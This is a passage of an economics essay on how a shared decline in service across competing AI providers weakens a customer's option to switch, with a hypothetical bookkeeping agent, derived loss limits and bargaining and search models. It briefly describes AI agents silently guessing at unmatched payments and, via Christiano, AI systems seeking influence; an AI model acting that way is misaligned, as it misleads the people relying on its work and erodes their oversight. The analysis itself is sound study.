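# Correlated drift across competing AI providers and the principal's outside option

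## Agents, agency loss and the option to go elsewhere

Correlated drift is a shared decline in service across competing AI providers. For people who delegate work to an AI system, the usual protection against poor service is the freedom to switch providers. That freedom protects them less when the other providers are getting worse too.

A hypothetical firm of forty people uses an AI agent to keep its accounts. An AI agent is a language model that can open files, use software and carry out a task with many steps by itself. This one matches payments to invoices, posts entries and closes the books each month. Two years ago it queried any payment it could not match. Now it assigns most of them to the most likely account, and the firm discovers some of the errors at year end and never finds others. The firm let its bookkeeper go when it bought the service. Three other companies sell agents for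 the same job, so the finance director tries each for a month. Nobody has set out to cheat the firm, but all three agents guess at unmatched payments about as often as the current one, so the firm stays with its provider.

The firm is invented, but some of its problems have appeared in tests. Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Accounting*, gave nine leading models 160 month-end bookkeeping tasks set in ten made-up companies. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the criteria that accountants had written for a good answer. Benchek and colleagues also examined a sample of 74 failures from the three best models, each from a different company, and found that they "fail in very similar ways". The models mostly found the right documents and then reasoned badly about them. On one task, two of them reported the floor area of a single new lease as the total for the whole company.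 The sample may overstate how similar the models are, because the material was chosen partly because three earlier models scored badly on it, which favours mistakes that models share. A test at one date also cannot show that rivals are acquiring a fault together.

Such errors built up in an older experiment by the research group Penrose, which had AI models keep a real software company's books using a year of its data, with a human accountant's books as the baseline. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)*, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's after the first month. Errors later compounded in every model, and the final balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars.

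### What counts as agency loss

Economists call the firm the *principal*, meaning the person or organisation that delegates work and bears the result. Whoever does the work is the *agent*. Michael Jensen and William Meckling gave the relationship its standard definition in 1976. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts that they counted among its costs the principal's spending on watching the agent and the agent's spending on binding itself to behave. They also counted the residual loss, which is the value still lost because the agent's decisions differ from the ones the principal would have made. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) applies residual loss to AI systems and calls it agency loss, with a separate term for the part that comes from a system adapting beyond its mandate.

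*Agency loss*, written L, is the gap between the value the principal would get from a perfectly faithful agent of the same ability and the value it actually gets. It excludes the price of the service, so a firm that pays a great deal for flawless bookkeeping suffers no agency loss. It also excludes errors that come from the limits of the technology. If no available model can work out a complicated lease, the resulting error is not agency loss, because a perfectly faithful agent of the same ability would have made it too.

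In practice, ability and faithfulness are hard to tell apart. For 93 of the 160 tasks in the tests by Benchek and colleagues, no model produced a full solution on any attempt, which looks like inability. But one model, Muse Spark 1.1, got 21.5% of the tasks entirely right at least once in eight tries, while no model got more than 2.6% right on all eight. Muse Spark could therefore do some tasks that it sometimes failed. The scores don't show how much of that inconsistency is carelessness and how much is luck.

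*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) defines agency loss more broadly, as the gap between the outcome the principal intended and what the system does, including failures due to inability. It attributes this loss to the agent both knowing things the principal does not and having conflicting goals. Requiring conflicting goals seems too strong for the bookkeeping case, where the firm loses money from a guessed entry even though its agent gains nothing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes AI agents that produce residual loss "without any divergence of interest", because nobody can write an objective down completely and because the agent acts on material its principal never sees. Incentive pay, the classic remedy for a wayward manager, does not reduce this kind of loss.

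### The participation constraint

A principal's *outside option* is what it would get by leaving its current provider for the best alternative. The *participation constraint* is the condition that a party stays in an arrangement only if staying is worth at least as much as leaving.

Textbooks usually impose the participation constraint on the agent. *Efficiency wages and executive compensation*, a dissertation on pay, takes as standard a version in which the worker must receive at least the "reservation utility", which is what the worker could get by turning the job down. An AI agent does not normally turn jobs down. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (2026) accordingly models the AI as an executor with no participation decision, and applies the constraint only to the human relationship between client and wealth manager. For AI services, the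 relevant constraint is therefore the customer's. *Delegation Rights* (2026) formulates it for software agents that operate a person's online accounts. The benefit of using the agent, minus the trouble of authorising, configuring and monitoring it, must be at least what the person would get by operating the account by hand.

Some made-up figures show why this looks like a cap on agency loss. Suppose faithfully kept books are worth $200,000 a year to the firm and the AI provider charges $20,000. A human bookkeeper, after salary, would leave the firm with $120,000 of value. The firm keeps the AI agent as long as

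200,000 − 20,000 − L ≥ 120,000,

so it will put up with a loss of at most $60,000. Now let a rival AI provider enter at the same price with a loss of only $10,000, and let moving be free. The firm will leave as soon as its own agent's loss passes $10,000. One competitor has cut the cap to a sixth of what it was.

The customer chooses the provider that would leave it with more, whatever the agent's motives, so losses from greed and sloppiness count the same. But the customer must be able to see the loss, or at least tell which provider's is smaller, and that is hard when errors in a ledger go unnoticed.

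### Hanson, Christiano and the size of the loss

In the spring of 2019, two writers on AI began to argue over whether the economics of agency gives any reason to expect catastrophic losses. In March, *What failure looks like*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019), described a catastrophe without a sudden robot coup. Machine learning would get better at achieving goals that people can measure, such as reducing reported crime, but these would diverge from what people care about, such as preventing crime. Some systems would also come to seek influence, at first gaining it mainly by making themselves useful. Eventually society would be unable to recover from a "correlated automation failure", in which many systems failed together.

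The economist Robin Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, read this as a claim about agents, and replied that economists already know a good deal about them. He distinguished *agency rents*, the extra an agent can earn because others cannot see all that it knows and does, from *agency failure*, in which the principal gets less of what it wants. He thought both should grow roughly in proportion to the work delegated, so a principal who delegates twice as much gains and loses about twice as much, and still comes out ahead. He also saw no reason why smarter agents should be worse ones, since the standard models already assume perfectly rational agents and typically yield "limited and modest" rents and failures. He gave the example of a twelve-year-old monarch who needs advisers, and who is not obviously worse off when the candidates get smarter. Hanson concluded that the burden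 of argument falls on anyone who thinks AI is radically different.

Christiano answered that his argument did not depend on unusual losses. In the discussion under Hanson's post, he pointed out that the child does suffer when the king next door acquires much smarter advisers, because rivalry between the kingdoms forces the child, too, to defer more and more to advisers. Hanson asked for a concrete model in which both competitors end up worse off, but the exchange did not produce one.

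In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson (2020) asked Christiano whether his scenario implied enormous rents. He said that it did not, and that ordinary rents would make AI systems collectively richer, with the harm coming later from what they did with the wealth. People might be better off in absolute terms and still lose, because they care about their "fraction of influence over the future". Carlier and Davidson accepted that this is consistent with the economics, which studies how much an agent can extract but not how the agent will spend it.

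Carlier and Davidson also doubted that the existing models could settle much about AI in either direction. A change of assumptions can overturn the models' results, and in nearly all of them the principal knows every action open to the agent. After a long search and conversations with several contract theorists, they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. This weakens Hanson's appeal to the literature a good deal, but it doesn't supply the argument missing from the other side.

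At one point they themselves relied on exit, writing that if people could not enforce contracts with AI systems, people would "promptly realise and stop using AIs". This assumes that the customer notices the problem and has somewhere else to go. The forty-person firm might well not notice, and it no longer has a bookkeeper to go back to.

### Whether competition removes the rent

Carlier and Davidson expected competition to help limit rents. They reasoned that copying an AI system is easier than training another worker, so AI agents might face stiffer competition than people do. They also quoted an earlier paper on agency rents, which argued that a principal who could hold an auction among several "otherwise identical" agents would select the one with the smallest incentive problem, and so the smallest rent.

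In the comments, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked whether agents should bid against each other until no rent was left. He cited a textbook model with conflicting interests and imperfect monitoring in which the agent earns no rent, because the principal can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. He suggested that if rents survive only where competition is weak, they look more like monopoly profits than something specific to agency. Carlier and Davidson conceded that they had overstated their case, and changed a sentence from saying that agents *will* get some rents to saying that AI agents *could*. They still thought rents likely in practice, because eliminating them would require something close to perfect competition.

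Wei Dai has a strong case on rents. *Efficiency wages and executive compensation* supports it with simulations in which, across a wide range of settings, the worker received exactly the reservation utility more than 96% of the time. But a rent is something the agent receives, and a rival can offer to take less of it. Nobody receives anything from the guessed entries in the firm's ledger, so a rival cannot remove them by accepting lower pay. It can only make fewer of them, and whether any rival does so depends on how the rivals' systems behave.

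### Alternatives that move

An auction finds the least bad agent on offer but doesn't limit how bad that agent is. If the loss in the firm's example rises to $25,000 at all four AI providers, the finance director gains nothing by switching and stays. A year earlier, the firm would have left over any loss above $10,000, so it now tolerates $15,000 more, even though it hasn't become more patient or lost a negotiation. The option of hiring a bookkeeper still caps the loss the firm would tolerate at $60,000, provided that it could still hire one on the old terms.

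Competition is therefore reassuring only if the alternatives do not get worse along with the current provider. This is often a reasonable assumption for human agents, because one accountant's bad habits do not usually appear in every other accountant in the same year. Hanson's list of things that make agency harder includes agents who can easily coordinate. If AI systems declined together, the customer would be in much the same position as if the providers had coordinated, even without any agreement among them.

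The same assumption, in a more careful form, underlies the best recent theory on the optimistic side. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) studies a user who deals with several AI providers, each with its own aims. It proves that the user can do about as well as with a perfectly aligned system if some weighted average of the providers' aims is close to the user's. In one version, the user tests all the providers and signs up with the best. The paper's example is a doctor consulting medical models that each favour a different company's drugs, so that the biases cancel out. If every model also leaned towards prescribing a drug when none is needed, the favouritism would still average out but that lean would not, because no weighted average of errors in one direction is zero. The result can fail even with a suitable spread of aims. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic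 Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) shows that if providers must offer all users a single policy, competition may settle on models that give users no useful information.

A customer in late 2026 might gain little by switching providers. In DualEntry's *The 2026 Accounting AI Benchmark* (2026), a software vendor's test of 101 accounting tasks, most of the newest models score between 76% and 82%. Models with similar totals can still make quite different mistakes, and the scores don't measure drift.

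If all AI providers decline together, can the loss a principal will tolerate keep rising even though no system is trying to take anything? If rival AI systems cannot limit that loss, what can?

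## The limit on tolerated loss when the alternative is another AI

The limit on the loss a principal will tolerate follows from the participation constraint. The short derivation below is not a published result, though most of its steps closely resemble existing work in economics. It gives two limits, one set by rival AI providers and the other by the option of doing without AI. A decline shared by all providers raises the first limit by exactly as much as it raises the loss, so only the option of doing without AI can stop the decline.

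### Deriving the limit

Suppose a principal uses provider i. The gross value V is what the work would be worth, after paying the provider's price, if the AI system served the principal perfectly. The agency loss at provider i is L_i, so the principal gets V − L_i. For simplicity, all providers are equally able and charge the same price.

The principal has two kinds of alternative. It can move to a rival, provider j, pay the switching cost s (moving its records, retraining its staff) and get V − L_j − s. Or it can give up current AI systems and get h, the non-AI option, which for the forty-person firm means hiring a bookkeeper again. Recruitment and similar costs come out of h. The principal stays if staying is at least as good as every alternative:

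V − L_i ≥ V − L_j − s for every rival j, and V − L_i ≥ h.

V stands on both sides of the comparison with rivals, so it drops out, and the rival with the smallest loss is the one that matters. Rearranging the comparison with h gives L_i ≤ V − h. Putting these together, the principal stays while

L_i ≤ min(lowest rival loss + s, V − h),

where "min" means the smaller of the two quantities. The lowest rival loss plus s is the *relative limit*, the most loss a principal tolerates before moving to a rival AI provider. V − h is the *absolute limit*, the most it tolerates before giving up current AI systems altogether.

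Now divide each provider's loss into two parts, L_i = c + e_i. The common drift c has raised the loss at every provider by the same amount. The provider-specific part e_i is everything else, including whatever loss the provider started with. The relative limit becomes

c + e_i ≤ c + (lowest rival e) + s,

and subtracting c from both sides leaves

e_i − (lowest rival e) ≤ s.

The common drift has disappeared. Rivals constrain how much worse one provider can be than another, but not how bad they all are. The absolute limit has no c on its other side to cancel, so there the common drift remains:

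c ≤ V − h − e_i.

### A worked example

Let V = 100, h = 40 and s = 5, and let providers A, B and C have losses of 10, 12 and 15. The principal uses A, and the best rival is B, so the relative limit on A's loss is 12 + 5 = 17. The absolute limit is 100 − 40 = 60.

| Change from the start | Loss at A | Relative limit | Absolute limit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 17 | 60 | Stays with A and gets 90 |
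| A alone worsens by 20 | 30 | 17 | 60 | Moves to B and gets 83 |
| All three worsen by 20 | 30 | 37 | 60 | Stays with A and gets 70 |
| All three worsen by 50 | 60 | 67 | 60 | Gets 40 with A or without AI |
| All three worsen by 50, and V rises to 150 | 60 | 67 | 110 | Stays with A and gets 90 |

A's service is equally bad whether A alone worsens by 20 or all three providers do. A loses the customer if it worsens alone but keeps the customer if all three worsen, because B would then bring a loss of 32 plus a switching cost of 5. After the shared decline, A's loss is still 7 below the relative limit, as it was at the start, and a shared decline of 1,000 would leave the same gap.

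Once common drift passes 43, the absolute limit is the lower of the two. A's loss reaches that limit after rising by 50, and beyond that point the principal does better without AI. By then the principal has tolerated a loss of 60, although at the start a loss of 18 would have made it switch to B.

If V then rises to 150, perhaps because newer models can take on more of the work, the absolute limit rises to 110, leaving room for another 50 of drift. The principal gets 90, the same as at the start, but the loss is six times as large. A finance director who compared this year's results with the first year's would see nothing wrong. Seeing the loss would require comparing the results with what a faithful agent of the same ability would now deliver, and nobody has such an agent.

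The same cancellation that makes customers more lenient when every system gets worse makes them stricter when every system improves. If all three providers reduce their losses by 8, to 2, 4 and 7, the relative limit falls to 9, so A could no longer keep the customer at its original loss of 10.

A's loss need not rise to the limit and might stay at 10 for good. Muthoo (2009) makes the corresponding point about bargaining in *Outside Options*. An economist negotiating pay at one university while holding a fixed offer from another must get at least that offer to take the job, but it is far from clear whether she will get more. The example holds the outside offer fixed for simplicity. The two universities are similar, though, and a cut in public funding could easily shrink both offers at once.

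### Outside options that move

Textbook contract theory usually treats the agent's outside option as constant, as Martimort and Stole (2022) point out in *Participation constraints in discontinuous adverse selection models*. They describe work since 1989 in which it varies between agents, for example because rival principals compete for them or because some agents own productive assets. Jullien (2000), in *Participation constraints in adverse selection models*, characterised the best contract a principal can offer when the agent's outside option depends on something only the agent knows about itself. In the usual models, the agents left with no surplus are at one end of the range of agent types. Jullien found that they can be in the middle, and that the principal may not deal with some agents at all.

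In this work the outside option varies between agents, whereas a shared decline changes it over time for everyone, but the same algebra applies. Martimort and Stole simplify their problem by subtracting the outside option from the agent's payoff and requiring that the difference not be negative. Anything that lowers both by the same amount does not change the difference, so c cancels. A model that sets the outside option to zero at the start, as many do for convenience, therefore cannot represent a shared decline.

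The absolute limit also differs between customers in the same market, because it depends on what each could get without AI. With V at 100 and A's loss starting at 10, a firm that still employs a good bookkeeper and could get 70 without AI would give up on AI after 20 of common drift. A firm that could get only 10 would keep using AI until the drift reached 80.

In the labour market, too, an outside option can get worse along with the current arrangement. Oyer (2002), in *Why Do Firms Use Incentives That Have No Incentive Effects?*, offers an explanation for why large companies give stock options to ordinary employees, whose work hardly moves the share price. In his model, changing pay contracts is costly and employees' outside opportunities rise and fall with their own firm's performance, so companies use options to adjust pay automatically. Chang (2001) explained in an article for Stanford's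 business school that in a bad year the options lose most of their value, but the company can still expect to keep its staff because outside offers have shrunk too. AI customers are in a similar position after a shared decline across providers, because they are worse off but have no better alternative.

Chang also described an employee whose outside options don't move with the employer's fortunes, a web master at a financial services company who could leave for the technology sector. The company may have to pay the web master more than the going rate, since its share price is a poor guide to what the web master could earn elsewhere. The parallel with AI is limited because companies choose these pay schemes deliberately and wages recover after a slump. But the comparison does show that people stay in a worsening job when their alternatives worsen too, even if employers don't collude.

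### Why doing without AI sets the level

Economists encountered the same cancellation when estimating demand. In *Automobile Prices in Market Equilibrium*, Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes (1995) let each consumer in their model choose among the competing cars or take an "outside alternative", which was to buy none of them. They explained that they could model total demand for cars as a function of prices and features only because they included that alternative. Bugni, Horowitz and Zhang (2026), in *Demand estimation without knowledge of outside good shares*, quote a later survey's blunter statement that without an outside good, "the market demand elasticity would always be zero". A general price rise could then never reduce the total number of cars sold.

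In the logit model, the simplest that Bugni and colleagues set out, each product has a weight that depends on how attractive it is. Its market share is its weight divided by 1 plus the sum of all the weights, where the 1 represents buying nothing. Suppose three AI services have weights of 5, 3 and 1. The total is 10, so they serve 50%, 30% and 10% of potential customers, and 10% do without. A decline that lowers the value of every service by the same amount multiplies all the weights by the same factor. If that factor is one ninth, the weights add up to 1, the total is 2, and half of all potential customers do without. The remaining customers still divide 5 to 3 to 1. If the formula left out the 1, so that customers could not choose to buy nothing, the decline would not change any service's market share.

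The limit therefore depends on the outside option, the quantity researchers know least about. Bugni and colleagues cite a survey of 29 papers in leading journals that used this family of models. Of these, 24 relied on ad hoc assumptions about the outside option or market size, and only 5 checked how far their results depended on them. The forty-person firm has a similar problem, because it has not kept its own books for two years and can only guess at h. If h could be anywhere from 20 to 60, then with V at 100 the firm's absolute limit could be anywhere from 80 down to 40.

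Search theory contains a starker example of rivals failing to hold down a level. *Firm pricing with consumer search* (Anderson and Renault, 2016) explains a 1971 result of Peter Diamond's. Several firms sell an identical product at the same constant cost, and every buyer values it at some amount r. A buyer sees one price for free and pays a small search cost to see each further price. Suppose all the firms charge less than r. Any one of them can then charge slightly more, because a buyer who has seen its price will not pay the search cost to save a smaller amount. The same is true for every other firm, so the price rises to r, the most a buyer would pay. With no search cost, competition between just two of these firms would have pushed the price down to the firms' own cost.

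In Diamond's market, as in the AI case, competition limits only how much sellers differ from one another, and the buyer's willingness to go without sets the overall level of price or loss. But Diamond's firms raise their prices on purpose, and Anderson and Renault explain that firms have a reason to undercut each other again if some buyers can see every price for free. Easier comparison does not have the same effect on shared drift, because c cancels from the formula even when s is zero. It helps the AI customer only if some provider can offer a system with less of the common loss.

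Both terms of the formula also appear in research on switching costs, usually in separate models. In the simplest model in *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006), a seller that has already won a customer can charge up to its rival's cost plus the switching cost, which has the same form as the relative limit. In other models the paper mentions, the cap is the buyer's reservation price, the most the buyer would pay for the product at all. The simplest model assumes that the reservation price is always higher than the rival's cost plus the switching cost, so it never limits what the seller can charge. This is reasonable for a market with stable costs, but a shared decline eventually makes the assumption false, as it did in the worked example when the drift passed 43.

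Farrell and Klemperer mostly discuss high prices, but they note that sellers can exploit a locked-in customer just as well with low quality. Switching costs can also be surprisingly large. They cite a 1999 study by Matthew Shum, who estimated that households changing their breakfast cereal bore an average implicit cost of $3.43, more than the price of any brand in the data. A large switching cost s lets A fall further behind B before it loses the customer, but it does not change c.

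In their simple model, a locked-in customer overpays later but pays no more in total, because sellers foresee that profit and compete for it by selling below cost at first. This comforting result does not carry over to shared drift. No provider receives what the customer loses, so providers have no future profit to compete for, and no early discount offsets the loss.

### Three meanings of "without limit"

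Somebody who says that tolerated loss can rise "without limit" might mean three quite different things.

One claim is that rivals do not limit common drift. This follows from the cancellation alone whenever the drift is fully shared, and it can be true even if the loss stops at 60.

A stronger claim is that the loss eventually exceeds every finite amount. The principal leaves when the loss exceeds V − h, so this claim requires V − h to grow without limit, either because V rises or because h falls. If V − h starts at 60 and grows by 30, then 15, then 7.5, with each increase half the last, it keeps growing but never reaches 120. A single rise in V to 150 allows only 50 more drift.

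The strongest claim is that the principal's net payoff, V − L_i, keeps falling indefinitely. A principal that sees its losses and can leave for its outside option, h, never accepts less than h, so its payoff can keep falling only if h does too. Growth in V cannot cause this decline, because if h is 40, the principal gets at least 40 whether V is 100 or a million.

The principal's payoff can rise even while the loss grows without limit. Suppose the value of the work, V, starts at 100 and rises by 10 a year, while A's loss starts at 10 and rises by 8 a year. After fifty years, the work is worth 600 and the loss is 410. The principal's payoff has risen from 90 to 190, but its share of the value has fallen from nine tenths to less than a third. This looks more like Christiano's worry, that people might be better off in absolute terms and still lose their share, than like a collapse in service.

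Of the three claims, the least plausible is that h could fall without limit. It can certainly fall. The forty-person firm let its bookkeeper go, and if enough firms do the same, bookkeepers will become harder to find. But the non-AI option includes not doing the work at all, which for most businesses limits how far h can fall. *A Dynamic Principal Agent Problem with One-sided Commitment* (2022), a mathematical study of contracts that agents can quit, assumes that the principal replaces an agent who leaves. It adds that she might instead run the firm herself or close it, and that the model would then need a separate value for her outside option. Closing a limited company costs its owners roughly what they have put into it. A hospital or a tax authority cannot close so easily, and its lower limit might be very low, but it is hard to see how any one organisation's payoff could fall forever.

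### The argument for an unlimited slide

The claim that the loss passes every finite figure deserves a more careful statement, because it is the one that would make the participation constraint useless as a cap on loss. The argument for it needs four premises:

1. Every rival to which the principal could switch also supplies a current AI system.
2. The drift is shared, so the loss rises by the same amount at all of them.
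3. The drift keeps coming, and nothing pushes it back.
4. The non-AI option gives way, so that V − h always stays ahead of the loss.

It follows that the principal never leaves and that its loss eventually exceeds any fixed amount. The argument is valid, and none of its premises concerns the goals of a provider or an AI system. But the conclusion requires all four premises to hold indefinitely, and each supports a different part of the argument.

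Suppose a traditional bookkeeping practice, staffed by people, still sells the service and would leave the principal with 75. This raises h from 40 to 75 and cuts the absolute limit to 25, so the principal leaves once common drift reaches 15 instead of 50. The practice has this effect as long as it stays in business and doesn't get worse, even though it is not as good as the AI systems were at their best, when A left the principal with 90.

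A single provider that does not share the drift is enough to limit the loss the principal tolerates from the others. If B's loss holds steady at 12, the relative limit stays at 17, and the principal leaves A once A's loss has risen by 7. If B's loss rises half as fast as A's, A keeps the principal longer, until A's loss has risen by 14 to 24 and B's stands at 19. The principal then moves to B, where its loss keeps rising at B's slower pace. In the long run, the principal's loss grows only as fast as it does at the provider that drifts least, however badly the others drift. Evidence that providers resemble each other on average therefore does not establish the premise of shared drift, which must hold for every provider.

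If something pushes the loss back down harder the higher it rises, the common drift levels off, possibly well below either limit, and the principal never needs to leave.

If the non-AI option does not deteriorate, the tolerated loss stops growing at V − h. In the example, a loss of 60 leaves the principal with 40, the same as it would get with no AI. The absolute limit therefore prevents the principal from ending up worse off than it would be without AI, but protects none of the benefit that AI could have brought.

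### Losses the principal does not notice

All of these limits apply only to losses the principal notices. Suppose it notices half of every loss, at its own provider and at the others. It will stay with A as long as half of A's loss exceeds half of B's by no more than 5, so A's loss can now exceed B's by 10 instead of 5, and the relative limit at the start rises from 17 to 22. The absolute limit rises more, from 60 to 120, because the principal gives up on AI only when the loss it notices passes 60. At that point it believes it is getting 40 but is actually getting −20.

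So h is a lower bound on the payoff the principal thinks it gets. Its true payoff can be well below h, and could fall indefinitely even with h fixed if the principal noticed a smaller and smaller share of a growing loss. Neither kind of limit applies to a loss the principal doesn't notice at all.

Hanson's *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* lists things that make agency harder, starting with information and actions hidden from the principal, then noisy information about results. Shared drift makes losses harder to see, because customers do much of their monitoring by comparing providers. If only the forty-person firm's own agent had begun guessing at unmatched payments, the firm might have found out during a month's trial of a rival that still asked about them. When every agent on the market guesses, a trial shows no difference, and the firm has to check its ledger against the bank statements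 itself.

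## Deliberate extraction and unintended drift

Two AI services can leave their customers equally worse off for different reasons. One provider may have worked out how much loss its customers will tolerate and be imposing exactly that much, while another may have let its system get worse without knowing what customers would accept. The customers' limits are the same in both cases, but below those limits the two kinds of loss behave differently, and the unintended loss is sometimes larger.

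### Changing only the alternative

*Strategic extraction* means that an agent takes as much as it can because it knows, or has learned, what the principal will tolerate. *Drift* is a change in the agent's service that would have happened whatever the principal would tolerate. One can tell them apart by varying only the value of the principal's alternative, *a*, and checking whether the agent treats a principal who stays any differently. Agency loss falls as *a* rises under extraction, at least over some range, but does not depend on *a* under drift.

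Suppose two firms have equally messy ledgers, use the same accounting agent, and check its work equally often. One let its bookkeeper go, and the other moved its bookkeeper to a different job. The agent is extracting if it guesses at more unmatched payments in the firm that has nobody to fall back on, and drifting if it guesses equally often in both.

Watching the market is not enough to tell deliberate extraction from unintended drift, because rivals' service rarely changes on its own. In a shared decline, the rivals' service and the current provider's get worse over the same months. A customer would see the same pattern if its provider were exploiting the rivals' weakness.

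### When an alternative affects a bargain

Even a deliberate bargainer ignores some changes in the other side's alternative. In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) argued that an alternative has no effect on the deal unless a bargainer would actually take it, a claim now known as the *outside option principle*. Economists had often assumed instead that each side receives the value of its alternative and the two then divide whatever is left, an approach Binmore, Shaked and Sutton called naive.

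Suppose a principal and an agent are equally patient and have 100 to divide, and the agent gets nothing if the principal leaves. The older method and the principle then give quite different answers. The last column shows how low the principal's payoff can go if nobody bargains and the service drifts.

| Principal's alternative | Principal gets, if the alternative is the starting point | Principal gets, under the outside option principle | Lowest payoff under drift |
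|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 65 | 50 | 30 |
| 55 | 77.5 | 55 | 55 |
| 70 | 85 | 70 | 70 |

Watson's model in *On the Outside-Option Principle with One-Sided Options* (2020) shows where the 50 comes from. In each round, a randomly chosen side proposes a division. If the other side refuses, they try again in the next round, and the delay makes any deal worth slightly less, say 1%. A principal who expects 50 from the next round will then accept 49.5 now, so the agent offers 49.5 and keeps 50.5. When the principal proposes, the shares are reversed, so each side gets 50 on average.

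If the principal has an alternative worth 30, it can refuse an offer and then either leave with 30 or wait for the equivalent of 49.5. The agent knows it would wait, so the threat to leave changes nothing. If the alternative is worth 70, the principal would leave, so the agent has to offer at least 70. The principal ends up with a little over 70, and the excess disappears as the loss from delay approaches zero.

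This reasoning predicted outcomes well compared with the conventional method in the experiment by Binmore and colleagues, but a later experiment gave it weaker support. *Specific investments, holdup, and the outside option principle* (2003) tested what the principle implies for someone who must invest before bargaining over the proceeds. If the other party has a good alternative, it gets that fixed amount and the investor keeps every extra pound the investment earns, so the investor should invest efficiently. Participants invested less than that. When the other party's alternative was too weak to matter, underinvestment was less of a problem than the theory predicted. People seem to respond less to the difference between strong and weak alternatives than the theory requires.

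The principle also complicates the test for extraction. If a principal's alternative rises from 20 to 40, a perfectly calculating bargainer still leaves the principal 50, and an observer might mistake this lack of response for drift. A lack of response is evidence of drift only if the alternative has improved enough to make leaving attractive.

### How firm the floor is

Deliberate bargaining can also produce prices other than 50. *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle* (Abreu and Manea, 2025) studies a seller who can trade with either of two buyers. Suppose the first values the good at 100 and the second at 30. The principle predicts a sale to the first buyer at 50, and this is what happens if everyone's plans depend only on the current situation. If plans can also depend on earlier rounds, very patient players can settle on any price from 50 to 100, with none of them able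 to gain by changing plans alone. The good may even go to the second buyer, or to the first after a costly delay.

Abreu and Manea recover the principle by adding two conditions. A buyer must not become dramatically more likely to get the good after talks with that buyer fail, and the seller must not approach a buyer hoping the talks will fail. Both conditions seem reasonable, but they are assumptions about behaviour. The result is mildly comforting for a principal in the seller's position, since the price can rise well above 50 but not fall below it.

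Watson found a case in which the principal's payoff falls below 50. It requires an alternative worth nearly as much to the two sides together as a deal. Suppose that if the principal leaves, the principal gets 30 and the agent gets 69.5. If both expect the principal to leave after any refusal, the agent only has to offer 30, and the principal's average payoff is 30.25. The principal really would leave, because waiting a round for 30.25 is worth slightly less than taking 30 immediately, so the low offer is rational. This should be rare between an AI provider and its customer, because a provider normally earns nothing from a customer who has left. It might arise if the customer's best alternative is a cheaper plan from the same company.

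Bargaining power matters more in practice. In Watson's model, a principal with no useful alternative receives a share equal to its chance of making the proposal. If it proposes in one round out of ten, it gets 10 out of 100 from bargaining, instead of the 50 it would get by proposing half the time, and an alternative worth 30 then determines what it receives. A hospital group negotiating a large contract may have a roughly equal say. The forty-person firm subscribes on published terms and makes no proposals, so a provider that knew the firm's alternative could push it down to the value of that alternative.

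Under drift, no negotiation keeps even the hospital group's payoff at 50 or above. The payoff can fall to 30, the value of the group's alternative, before the group leaves. A powerful customer could therefore lose more from unintended drift than from deliberate extraction.

Drift, however, increases the loss more slowly than deliberate extraction does. In the earlier example with three providers, A's loss was 10, and the best rival's loss plus the switching cost set a limit of 17. An extractor with this information would move to 17 at its next update. If B and C then each worsened by 20, it would move to 37. A system that drifts by 1 a year would need seven years to reach 17 and might stop or reverse before then. If B and C drift with it, it never reaches the relative limit, and it takes fifty years to reach the absolute limit of 60.

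### When every rival extracts: the Diamond paradox

An extractor in a market of honest rivals can take only slightly more than they do. When every seller extracts, as in Peter Diamond's 1971 model, identical sellers all charge the most a buyer would pay. For example, the product might cost 20 to make and be worth 100 to each buyer, who sees one seller's price for free but must spend 5 in time and trouble to see another.

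Suppose every seller charges 20 and buyers expect this. One seller can raise its price to 24 without losing the buyers already there, because going elsewhere would cost them 5 and save them only 4. Once buyers expect to pay 24 everywhere, a seller can raise its price to 28 for the same reason. This can continue until the price reaches 100, above which buyers would go without.

A seller also gains nothing by cutting its price from 100 to 90, however many firms there are. Buyers learn a price only by visiting, so the cut attracts no new buyers and the seller earns less from those who were coming anyway. In the proof in Ellison's *Consumer Search*, each firm continues to serve only the buyers who visit it first.

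The steps from 20 to 24 to 28 are steps in an argument and need not occur in any real market. In Diamond's model, sellers choose their prices simultaneously and buyers correctly foresee them, so no price below 100 can be an equilibrium. We can't infer from this how quickly a real market would reach 100, or whether it would.

The buyers in this example gain nothing from buying. If the first visit also cost them something, none would come and the market would close, so Anderson and Renault let them see one price for free. Ellison instead lets each buyer purchase more units when the price is lower. The price then stops rising at the monopoly level, and buyers keep enough of a gain to make shopping worthwhile.

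Diamond's sellers are extractors by the test. If buyers discovered a homemade substitute that left each of them 40 better off, they would pay at most 60, and every seller would cut its price to 60. If the sellers were instead AI systems that had all drifted to a loss of 60, a new alternative would cause customers to leave but would not improve any of the systems.

The paradox no longer holds when some buyers see all the prices. Anderson and Renault describe a market where some buyers compare every price and the rest see only one. Sellers then vary their prices unpredictably, sometimes charging less to win the informed buyers and sometimes charging the others their full valuation. If production costs nothing, and there are g uninformed buyers per seller and i informed buyers in total, the lowest price is the valuation multiplied by g/(g + i). With two sellers, 100 buyers and a valuation of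 100, this price is about 67 when 20 buyers are informed and about 11 when 80 are.

Adding sellers can raise prices for buyers who don't compare them. When the number of informed buyers stays the same, each seller is less likely to be the cheapest and has more reason to focus on buyers who don't compare. Anderson and Renault report that uninformed buyers then pay more on average, while informed buyers pay less. Ellison notes that in a related model with very many sellers, almost all charge close to the monopoly price.

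The paradox also disappears when products differ, because buyers then have a reason to look further even if they expect the same price everywhere. In a two-seller version that Ellison describes, each product suits some buyers better than others. If production costs 20, a visit costs 5 and the worst possible mismatch costs a buyer 40, the price settles at about 47, provided buyers value the product highly enough. If search were free, the price would be 40.

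A customer who tests every AI system on the market can discipline providers that deliberately extract value, because one of them will gain by offering that customer a better deal. Testing does not correct shared drift in the same way, because a provider's desire to win the customer does not by itself reduce its system's errors.

### Executive pay, where extraction and drift mix

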